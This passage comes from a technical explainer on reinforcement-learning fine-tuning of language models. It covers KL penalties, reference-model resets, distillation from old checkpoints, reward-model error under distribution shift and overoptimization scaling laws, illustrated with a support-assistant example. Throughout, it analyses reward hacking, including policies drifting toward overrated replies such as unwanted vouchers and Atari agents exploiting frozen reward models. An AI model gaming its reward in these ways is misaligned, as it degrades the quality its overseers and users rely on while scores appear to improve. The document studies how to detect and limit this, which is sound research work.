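This estimate is correct on average over the policy's samples, but single values can be very large. If the policy samples a token to which it now assigns a probability of 0.1% and the reference model assigns 90%, the estimate for that token is 892 nats. A few such tokens could produce spikes like those that Liu and colleagues saw in their KL measurements. A reset would remove the spikes because ρ returns to 1 everywhere, but a different estimator might also remove them.

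The reference model can also be reset whenever the policy diverges too far from it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained models that reasoned in English to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai, raising the required share of reasoning steps in the target language from 10% to 95%. The initial KL constraint slowed this change because it kept the policy close to a model that reasoned in English. They replaced the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, and used a KL coefficient of 0.001. With an 8-billion-parameter model, 77.1% of answers on one mathematics benchmark were both correct and in the right language, compared with 74.2% for a method that simply rewarded responses in that language. On another benchmark, accuracy in English was 45.0%, compared with 46.1%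 for a model trained only on correctness. The method thus changed the language of reasoning with little loss of accuracy in English, at least in mathematics, but these results too are for the whole method and don't isolate the effect of the resets.

Zhang and Zhang isolated the effect of resetting the reference model. Their algorithm trains directly towards equal KL-adjusted rewards for all responses to a prompt, so a fixed reference model gives it a fixed target. It averaged 32.96 on five mathematics benchmarks with a fixed reference model and 46.58 with regular resets. Resets made almost no difference to GRPO, which scored 42.64 with a fixed reference model and about 42.4 with resets. Some of these scores come from a single training run, but they suggest that the value of a reset depends heavily on how tightly the algorithm ties the policy to its reference model.

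### References that follow the policy

Instead of jumping every few hundred steps, a reference model can follow the policy continuously. After each update, the system moves the reference model's weights a small fraction α of the way towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta.$$

If the policy's weights move steadily in one direction, the gap between the policy and the reference model settles at the distance covered in (1 − α)/α steps. With α at 0.01, the reference model trails the policy by 99 steps, whether training lasts a thousand steps or a million. The penalty therefore stops growing, but it no longer limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

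Several methods from 2023 and 2024 used this idea. TR-DPO updated the reference model in direct preference optimization by blending in the policy's weights or copying them. WARP used a moving average of the policy as the reference model, merged several separately trained policies, and then moved the result partway back towards their initial weights. Elastic Reset periodically reset the policy to its moving average and the average to the initial model. Unlike TR-DPO's updates, WARP and Elastic Reset thus kept using the initial weights.

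The online refiner of Ma and colleagues works on text instead of weights, using the frozen model to correct the policy's responses. In one case, a program with an indexing error compiled but failed its tests and scored −0.3, while the refiner's version scored the full 1.0. As the policy got better, the share of its responses that the refiner could improve fell below 10%, and more of the attempted corrections made the responses worse. Discarding the bad corrections kept them out of training but also left the frozen model with less and less influence.

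Ma and colleagues report a 30.8% gain over DAPO in the final comparison, but their own scores show that this is the gain over the model before training. The average pass rates on the four coding benchmarks were 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner, a relative gain of about 13% over DAPO. Training with the refiner also took 26.3 hours, compared with 17.8 for DAPO. In their earlier comparison with a fixed KL penalty, Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until training with the penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty until training was stable again. A fixed penalty would be expected to perform poorly under those conditions.

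### Training without the penalty

DAPO, published in 2025, dropped the KL term, and many later methods for training reasoning models did the same. Liu and colleagues summarise the argument that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning naturally diverges from its initial version, so a penalty only hinders training.

The case for dropping the old checkpoint is strongest when a program can check the answer. Ma and colleagues note that an early reason for the penalty was to limit distribution shift for the reward model. A unit test has no training distribution, so it grades a program the same way however unusual the program looks.

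But the penalty also helps keep outputs varied. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with no penalty and GRPO with a coefficient of 0.0001. Without the penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible outputs, fell sharply early in training and stayed low. This is a problem because GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same question, and there is little to compare if the answers are all alike.

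DAPO prevents this in other ways. PPO and GRPO limit how far one update can raise a token's probability, commonly to 1.2 times its previous value. DAPO sets a higher limit for increases than for decreases, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. In the NVIDIA runs the upper limit was 1.4, so training could raise a token's probability from 1% to 1.4% in one update before the limit applied. DAPO also skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, since these don't show which answers are better.

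Liu and colleagues found that DAPO's higher clipping limit, a small KL penalty and an adjustable entropy bonus each reduced entropy collapse, and their final method combined DAPO's techniques with the penalty. They suggest that the argument for removing the penalty applies mainly to raw base models, whereas they started from a checkpoint that could already reason coherently. A support assistant that the team has tested and approved is closer to that checkpoint than to a raw base model.

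The evidence from Ma and colleagues is less clear. Their run without any constraint collapsed, but it used PPO without DAPO's safeguards. They say that methods since DAPO have gradually dropped the KL penalty, but their settings for the DAPO baseline list a KL coefficient of 0.01, so that baseline may have included the penalty.

Checkable rewards also leave much behaviour unscored. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers in the right format, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero started from a base model that nobody had approved as an assistant, so these language problems were not a loss of approved behaviour. The example still shows that an explicit reward can replace some of an anchor's protection if the team has noticed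 the fault.

### What a chain of resets gives up

Zhang and Zhang also derive the combined effect of several resets when the scorer stays the same. If training finds the best policy in each round, the first round multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The next round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After T rounds,

$$\pi_T(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{T r(y)/\beta}.$$

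This is the best policy for a single round with coefficient β/T, so five rounds at β = 5 produce the same policy as one round at β = 1.

For the assistant, this brings back the unwanted voucher with its mistaken score of 5. The table shows the voucher and the useful reply, which gives the refund date, over five rounds at β = 5, with a reset after each round.

| Round | Offers a voucher | Gives the refund date | KL from previous round | KL from January |
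|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0% | 29.0% | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 32.8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 35.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 37.0% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 28.9% | 34.1% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 26.5% | 0.10 | 1.67 |

The assistant improves for three rounds. By the fifth round it is worse than it was in January, though no single round moved it by more than about 0.10 nats. After ten rounds it would offer the voucher 98.7% of the time.

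The five steps add up to 0.26 nats, yet the assistant ends 1.67 nats from where it began. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, so the direct route from start to end can be longer than the sum of the steps.

Bell curves show how large the discrepancy can get. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$,

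$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2.$$

A divergence of 0.5 nats corresponds to moving the mean by 1. Ten such stages in the same direction move it by 10, so the divergence from the start is 10²/2, or 50 nats, although the divergences of the individual steps sum to only 5 nats. In general, T equal steps of ε nats in one direction end T²ε nats from the start. If the steps went in random, unrelated directions, the squared distances would add on average, and the expected divergence from the start would be Tε, or 5 nats in this example.

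A frozen reward model makes the unfavourable case more likely, because the same scoring error pushes the policy the same way in every round. If the team wanted to end a year of weekly resets within 0.5 nats of the January policy, and the policy moved in a constant direction, like the bell curve, each week's step could be at most 0.5/52², or about 0.0002 nats.

Resets also hide the problem from anyone reading only the training logs. The logged penalty shows the distance since the last reset, which never rises above 0.10 in the table. The team can keep the January checkpoint for measurement even after dropping it from the penalty. This requires one extra pass of that checkpoint over a sample of current replies.

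The team could also apply two penalties at once, with coefficient $\beta_1$ for distance from the latest checkpoint and $\beta_2$ for distance from January. The best policy in each round is then

$$\pi_{k+1}\ \propto\ \pi_k^{\,a}\,\pi_0^{\,1-a}\,e^{r/(\beta_1+\beta_2)},\qquad a=\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}.$$

Repeating this leads to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta_2}$, normalized, whatever the value of $\beta_1$. The recent checkpoint affects only how fast the policy approaches that limit, which depends on the January checkpoint. With $\beta_2$ = 5, the voucher would never exceed 2.5% of replies, but the useful reply would never exceed 33% either. Any lasting weight on the old checkpoint brings back the ceiling that the resets were meant to remove.

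The good results with resets do not contradict this. DeepSeek and NVIDIA used resets mostly with rewards that a program could check, where errors as systematic as the voucher error are less likely. DeepSeek was more cautious with learned reward models, the kind the support team uses. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of R1, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The benchmarks in the NVIDIA work also covered the same five areas as the training data, so the gains do not show what happened to other behaviour.

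### The old checkpoint as a teacher

An old checkpoint can also repair damage after it has happened. Suppose the team trains the assistant on new product manuals and finds that it no longer follows simple instructions, such as a request for a short answer. The January checkpoint still does. In on-policy distillation, the current assistant writes a reply, and the frozen January checkpoint grades it. The score for token t is

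$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{Jan}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Suppose a customer asks for a two-sentence answer and the assistant starts a third sentence. If the assistant gave that sentence's first word a probability of 0.8 and the January checkpoint gives it 0.05, the score is −2.8, and training makes that continuation less likely.

The total score, averaged over the assistant's own replies, is minus the KL divergence from the January checkpoint, so on-policy distillation is the usual penalised objective without the reward. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on examples written by the teacher, which cover only the situations that the teacher gets into. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of the student's own replies, including its mistakes.

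In October 2025, Thinking Machines published an experiment in which training a language model on a company's internal documents weakened its ability to follow instructions. The researchers then used the original model as the teacher on general chat prompts. This restored most of the lost ability, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

The choice of prompts matters because the old checkpoint penalises new knowledge as well as bad habits. If the manuals introduce a product that did not exist in January, the assistant might give its name a probability of 0.9 where the old checkpoint gives 0.001. The score for that token is −6.8, much worse than the score for the unwanted third sentence. The team should therefore distil on ordinary conversations and leave out questions about the new products. The team must also know what the assistant has lost, or at least choose prompts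 broad enough to include it.

### Forgetting and distance

If distance from an old checkpoint predicts forgetting, a team has a reason to watch that distance even when the reward is sound. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning damaged older abilities less. The best predictor of the damage was the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task, so a team can calculate it without data from the old tasks.

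Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and on-policy training tends to find one near the starting point because it makes some of the model's existing answers more likely. Supervised examples can pull a model towards answers it would almost never have given. In a small experiment, they built supervised examples that solved the task with as little divergence as possible, and training on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. That suggests that distance from the starting point matters more than the type of training. The link between distance and forgetting is still a correlation across the models and tasks they tried, and low divergence on refund questions does not guarantee that the assistant still handles complaints well.

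This finding might seem to favour holding the model as still as possible. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, show the cost of doing so too strictly. They trained an image classifier on a series of tasks and compared several ways of preventing it from forgetting the earlier ones. One was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty of the form

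$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight i after an earlier task, $F_i$ estimates how important that weight was for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the network's internal responses to a fixed set of test images hardly changed, but it learned later tasks poorly.

Other methods constrained the weights less. Learning without Forgetting holds the network's outputs near their earlier values, which resembles a KL penalty. It preserved performance on old tasks better than unprotected training did and still allowed new learning. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data, preserved that performance best, although the network's internal responses drifted steadily even while accuracy stayed high. A second type of network, trained with replay on 18 simple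 cognitive tasks, kept its accuracy at 95% or more on almost all of them, although the correlation between its early and late internal activity fell to 0.59.

EWC's poor results could have come from too large a λ, and Si and Qin say they did not match the methods for performance. They therefore ran a more controlled test, in which they kept replay and added a penalty for changes in the network's internal responses to images from the first task. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy on the first task held up, but accuracy on new tasks fell. The network had not needed its old internal state to keep its old behaviour, and preserving that state used up some of its capacity to learn.

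These were small networks on classification and cognitive tasks, so the numbers are weak evidence about language models. But the result does support anchoring what a model does rather than its weights. The KL penalty already does this by comparing outputs, though it protects the model's behaviour only in the situations where that comparison is made.

### Prompts that training never samples

The KL penalty is an average over prompts from the training data, so it doesn't measure changes in the policy's replies to prompts that never appear there. Those replies can still change, because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. For example, training an assistant on refund questions can change its reply to a bereaved customer who wants to close an account.

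Rare prompts are almost as poorly covered. If one chat in 100,000 concerns a bereavement and the team trains on 10,000 chats a week, the chance that at least one appears in a given week is about 10%. In the other weeks, nothing measures how training affects such chats. Raising β does not help, because β multiplies a term that does not include them. On-policy distillation has the same limit, since the old checkpoint can correct only the replies it scores, and experience replay protects only tasks with stored examples.

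Even on a prompt that does appear, the penalty can miss the loss of a rare but important behaviour. Suppose the January checkpoint passes 2% of a certain kind of complaint to a human. If the assistant stops doing this and keeps its other replies in proportion, its divergence from the January checkpoint is only −ln(0.98), or 0.02 nats. The assistant never writes the missing reply, so the team can't see from its samples what has been lost. The divergence in the other direction, of the January checkpoint from the assistant, is infinite because the checkpoint still produces replies that the assistant now gives zero probability.

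The team can measure that direction by storing some of the January checkpoint's replies and checking how probable they are under the current assistant. The stored set should include situations that are rare in live traffic, such as bereavements, threats and requests in unusual languages. This would catch losses that the training penalty misses, but only in situations that somebody thought to include.

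## Why a fixed reward model misjudges new behaviour

The support team trained its reward model on comparisons of replies from the January version of the assistant. By autumn, the reward model was scoring more and more replies of kinds that people had rarely or never labelled.

### A shift towards the errors

A new product or a new group of customers can also change the replies, but those changes are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. Training, however, makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those the reward model has mistakenly scored too high.

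If the score r is the true reward r* plus an error δ, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy equals $e^{r^*/\beta}\times e^{\delta/\beta}$. Overrating a reply therefore raises its probability as much as an equal increase in its true reward would.

Suppose all the replies to a question are equally good, but the reward model scores half of them 0.5 too high and the other half 0.5 too low. The average error over the reference model's replies is zero. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy writes the overrated half 88% of the time, which raises the average error to 0.38. If the errors instead follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation s, and are independent of the true reward, the average error under the best policy is s²/β, so doubling s quadruples the average error.

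Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. In the traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable reward there, because in ordinary human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Once training optimised speed, that correlation no longer held, and commutes became longer than under the original driving policy.

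### How large the error can become

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on the average error. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution of prompts and replies in the labelled data, and $D_{\text{new}}$ the distribution that the current assistant produces. An average over the new replies equals an average over the old ones in which each reply counts in proportion to how much more common it has become:

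$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\delta]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\delta],\qquad w=\frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The average of w² over the old data is 1 + χ², from the definition of the chi-squared divergence, so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\delta]\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_{\text{new}}\,\|\,D_{\text{old}})}\ \times\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\delta^2]}.$$

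The last factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on data like its training data. The factor before it is the most that changing the policy can multiply that error.

Suppose the reward model scores 1% of January's replies 1.0 too high and the rest exactly right. Its root-mean-square error on those January replies is √(0.01 × 1²), or 0.1. The table shows what happens as the assistant produces more replies like the overrated 1%.

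| Share of replies that are overrated | Average error | Limit from the formula | KL from January (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (January) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.61 |

If a policy writes only overrated replies, the reward model's error on them is 1.0, which is ten times the root-mean-square error and exactly the limit. Training will push the assistant towards these replies. If all replies are actually equally good, the best policy writes overrated ones 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and more than 99% at β = 0.1.

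A second reward model might be off by 0.1 on every reply, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.1, but no policy's replies can have an average error above 0.1. The two models look equally accurate on old data, but the first is ten times as dangerous to optimise against.

Tang and colleagues also separate changes in the prompts from changes in the replies. Each has its own multiplier, and the multiplier in the formula is at most their product. If refund disputes grow from 5% of chats to 20%, the prompt multiplier is about 1.2. The reply multiplier depends on the worst prompt, so it is at least 10 if the assistant gives only replies from the overrated 1% on even one kind of question. Testing the assistant on more prompts reduces the sampling noise in the average score, but it doesn't lower either multiplier or remove the reward model's error from that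 average.

The formula is more useful for explaining the problem than for calculating a limit on the error. For whole responses, the multiplier quickly becomes very large because it compounds over tokens. If 1 + χ² is only 1.05 at each token, the multiplier for a 200-token reply is about 130. With scores between 0 and 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the limit on the average error would be 13, although no error on that scale can exceed 1. If the assistant does something that could never have appeared in the labelled data, the divergence is infinite and the formula gives no limit. The team also can't measure the root-mean-square error directly, because it can't recover the true reward from people's choices between replies.

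### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Before using a reward model, a team usually sets aside some of the labelled comparisons and counts how often the model agrees with people on them. Suppose the overrated 1% of replies are slightly worse than the rest, and the reward model always prefers them to sound replies but gets every other comparison right. Only about 2% of January's pairs contain both an overrated reply and a sound one, so held-out accuracy is about 98%. That would be exceptional, since people themselves often disagree about which reply is better.

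Once half of the assistant's replies are overrated, half of all pairs contain one overrated reply and one that isn't, and the reward model's accuracy on current replies has fallen to 50%. Its accuracy on the held-out January test set is still 98%, and enlarging that set would only make this estimate more precise.

Fresh comparisons can also mislead. If training continues until the reward model overrates every reply by 1.0, its accuracy on pairs of current replies returns to 100%, because the equal errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. These pairs cannot show that the assistant has become worse, so the support team should also include pairs that compare a current reply with the January checkpoint's reply to the same customer.

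### Early experiments in games

Experiments with Atari games showed the problem years before chat assistants were widely used. Christiano and colleagues tested how much it mattered to collect comparisons throughout training by also running a version that collected them all at the start. The Atari experiments used 5,500 comparisons and averaged results over three runs. A program made the comparisons using the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the results.

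The reward model trained only on early clips did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any. The resulting volleys were extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations the agent encountered changed during training, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips may have contained few examples of winning points, since an untrained Pong agent loses nearly every point.

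An obvious remedy is to freeze the reward model later, after it has seen good play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents first imitated human players, then trained against a reward model that kept learning from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. For each game, the researchers then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch against it for 50 million steps.

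New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing one, even though a finished model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

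These reward models had learned from clips of successful agents, and most matched the true score reasonably well on the behaviour of the agents they had trained with. But a new agent takes its own route through the game and can reach situations that the old agent never did, which the reward model may misjudge. A support team takes the same risk if it trains a new assistant with last year's reward model, even if that model worked well at the time.

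When the reward model kept learning, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop for a while and then recover, especially with noisy labels. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. Exploitative behaviour appeared in new clips once it became common, and the comparisons then corrected the reward model. (A later section covers how to collect fresh labels and what can go wrong.)

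The collapse occurred in only three of the nine games, and the published training curves show a single run for each of those three. The reward models were also small networks trained on a few thousand comparisons of game screens. A modern reward model starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text, so its errors may be rarer, but a policy optimised against it will still learn to exploit them.

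### Reweighting the old labels

If the labelled replies are no longer typical, a team could give more weight to those that resemble the assistant's current behaviour. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea that needs no new labels.

More data from the original policy would not solve the problem. A reward model can represent only some of the possible scoring rules, and people's real preferences are probably not among them. Fitting therefore finds the best available approximation for the replies in the data, and a different approximation may be best for other replies.

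Suppose a reward model can represent only straight lines. Let x be a reply's length in hundreds of words and let its true quality be 4x − x², which rises until 200 words and then falls. If the labelled replies are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words, the best line is 3x + 1/6, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.07. The assistant then learns to write longer replies, and at 400 words the line gives a score of 12.2, although the true quality is zero. More labels for short replies would only bring the fitted slope closer to 3, but the best slope for replies between 200 and 300 words is −1.

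In statistics, an estimate is consistent if it approaches the right value as the data grow. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ordinary reward-model fit is generally inconsistent for every policy after the original one. The policy updates that rely on it are therefore inconsistent too, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. This particular problem would disappear if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly, because one set of weights would then be best for every distribution of replies.

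The repair multiplies the loss on each labelled pair by an importance weight. For replies A and B to prompt x, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(A\mid x)\,\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{1}(A\mid x)\,\pi_{1}(B\mid x)},$$

where π is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the replies. The person's choice does not enter the weight, since the chance that someone prefers A to B is the same whichever policy wrote them.

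The assistant's rate of unwanted vouchers rose from 1% in January to 49.9%. A labelled pair with a voucher and a refund date now gets a weight of about 46, while a pair with a refund date and a handover to a human gets about 0.3. When the reward model is refitted, an error on vouchers therefore counts roughly 150 times as much as before relative to an error on handovers, which pushes the model to score vouchers accurately.

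Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem with a bumpy reward over two dimensions. Their reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the reward everywhere. With the reward model fixed, the true reward rose at first and then fell. With two reweighted refits, the policy came close to the best possible policy.

The language-model experiments used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward, to label the training pairs and later to measure how often the trained model's responses beat reference responses. The method refitted its learned reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table compares three rounds of the method, counting the original fit, with ordinary reinforcement learning and with DPO.

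| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DPO | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large. With GPT-4.1 nano as both the source of labels and the final judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on chat are about three points. Only the first row averages several runs.

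Much of the improvement may come from moving the reference model rather than from the weights. At each refit, the method also makes the current policy the new reference model for the KL penalty, because the new reward model is expected to be most accurate near that policy. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference model while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Tuning β in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method did.

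The weights were also much weaker than the theory requires. Each weight is a product over all the tokens in two responses, so raw weights can be extreme and a few pairs can dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes a pair with a raw weight of one million count only 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of 1. They acknowledge that flattening the weights brings back some bias. They tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, and the win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear pattern. That comparison did not include a power of zero, which would have given all pairs equal weight and shown how much the weights contribute. The results are therefore good evidence for the procedure as a whole but weak evidence for importance weighting.

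Calculating the weights also requires the original policy's probability for every labelled reply. The support team can get these probabilities if the January checkpoint wrote the replies and the team has kept it, which is another reason to archive old checkpoints. The team can't get them for replies written by human staff or by a vendor's model whose probabilities it cannot see. Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier method for DPO, uses only the current policy's probabilities. This adjustment is correct only if the original policy gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, Weighted Preference Optimization beat plain DPO in three of the six settings and did worse in the other three.

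Even perfect weights don't help if the labelled replies include no examples of the behaviour. If the January assistant asked for a customer's card number once in a million replies, a set of 10,000 labelled replies has a 1% chance of containing at least one such request. If it contains none, the team needs new labels.

### The cost of weighting by a frozen score

Theoretical work by Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, helps to explain why extreme weights are such a problem. They study a reward model used to produce a policy by the formula $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A reward model with small errors on the reference model's outputs can still produce a poor policy, because the exponential can magnify those errors where rewards are high. They therefore give high-reward examples extra weight when fitting the reward model,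 and judge it by the true reward of the policy it produces.

Their setting is simple enough for proofs. The inputs are random vectors, the true reward is a polynomial function of position along one hidden direction, and the reward model is a two-layer network. Within a bounded region, the true reward lost through errors in the fitted reward model is at most

$$\frac{2M}{\beta}\ \times\ \mathcal{D}\ \times\ \min_{c}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(\hat r-r^*-c)^2\big]}.$$

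Here M is the largest magnitude of the true reward in that region, $\hat r$ is the fitted reward, and ν is the weighted distribution used to fit it. The factor $\mathcal{D}$ grows when ν poorly covers the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. The constant c removes any error that is the same for every reply, since only differences between scores matter.

Compared with the Cauchy-Schwarz limit, this limit measures the error on the outputs the policy will move toward, and it shows the effect of β directly. Halving β doubles the first factor and can also worsen coverage and concentrate the weights on fewer examples.

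Higuchi and colleagues compare two ways to weight examples. The ideal scheme bases each example's weight on its own observed reward. A more practical scheme takes the weights from a frozen, imperfect reward model, but its guarantee includes an extra factor that can grow rapidly as β falls. The frozen model may put most of the weight on a narrow region that it scores highly, leaving few useful examples elsewhere. The range of β values that keep the error tolerable then shrinks.

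The method of Ackermann and colleagues is close to this practical scheme. If training reaches the best policy for the original reward model, the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one is $e^{r/\beta}$ divided by a constant, where r is the frozen model's score. The weights therefore reflect the frozen model's mistakes. Overrated replies get large weights, which helps the next fit correct their scores. But a good reply that the frozen model underrates becomes rare under the new policy, so the next fit nearly ignores the labels that could have corrected the mistake.

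Reweighting can severely reduce the information in the labelled data. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, 100,000 labelled pairs reweighted at β = 1 carry about as much information as 13,500 equally weighted pairs. At β = 0.5, they carry about as much as 34.

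## How far a policy can be optimized against a fixed scorer

The support team can't remove every error from its reward model, but it can decide how far to optimize the policy against that model. To do so, it needs to know where overoptimization begins.

### The scaling laws

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this in detail. They used a gold reward model in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response it scored higher in each pair. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

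They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but the chosen responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary output. Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the two as

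$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper limit rather than the exact value. If a model can give only two replies, each half the time, best-of-n can't move it by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in n attempts, which is usually true of long replies but not of yes-or-no answers.

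Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward, measured from its starting level, follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. These formulas come from trying several on the data, not from theory. The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

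Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},$$

and its height is β times that distance.

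The gold reward returns to its starting level when the bracket in each formula reaches zero. For best-of-n this happens at d = α/β, twice the distance at which the gold reward peaks. For reinforcement learning it happens at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, e times the peak distance. Since KL is the square of d, the corresponding KL is 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n and e², or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning.

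The table uses invented constants for illustration: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL from the start (nats) | Samples per reply for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | – | – | 1.08 (peak) |
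| 148 | – | – | 0 |

Here best-of-n would need 24 million samples per reply to lose its whole gain, which is more than any support team will draw. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the last one produced. In the experiments without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. At that rate, a run that peaks at step 1,000 loses its whole gain by about step 2,700.

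Each curve is fairly flat near its peak. At twice the KL where the gain peaks, best-of-n keeps 83% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning keeps 92%, whatever the values of α and β.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both in raising the gold reward and in lowering it, so a KL budget that suits one method does not suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

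### Why noise alone would not cause a decline

The usual explanation for overoptimization is Goodhart's law, but the law covers several different effects, which Gao and colleagues separate using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the true reward plus unrelated noise, and choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise. If true reward X and noise Z are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected true reward of a reply with score s is

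$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

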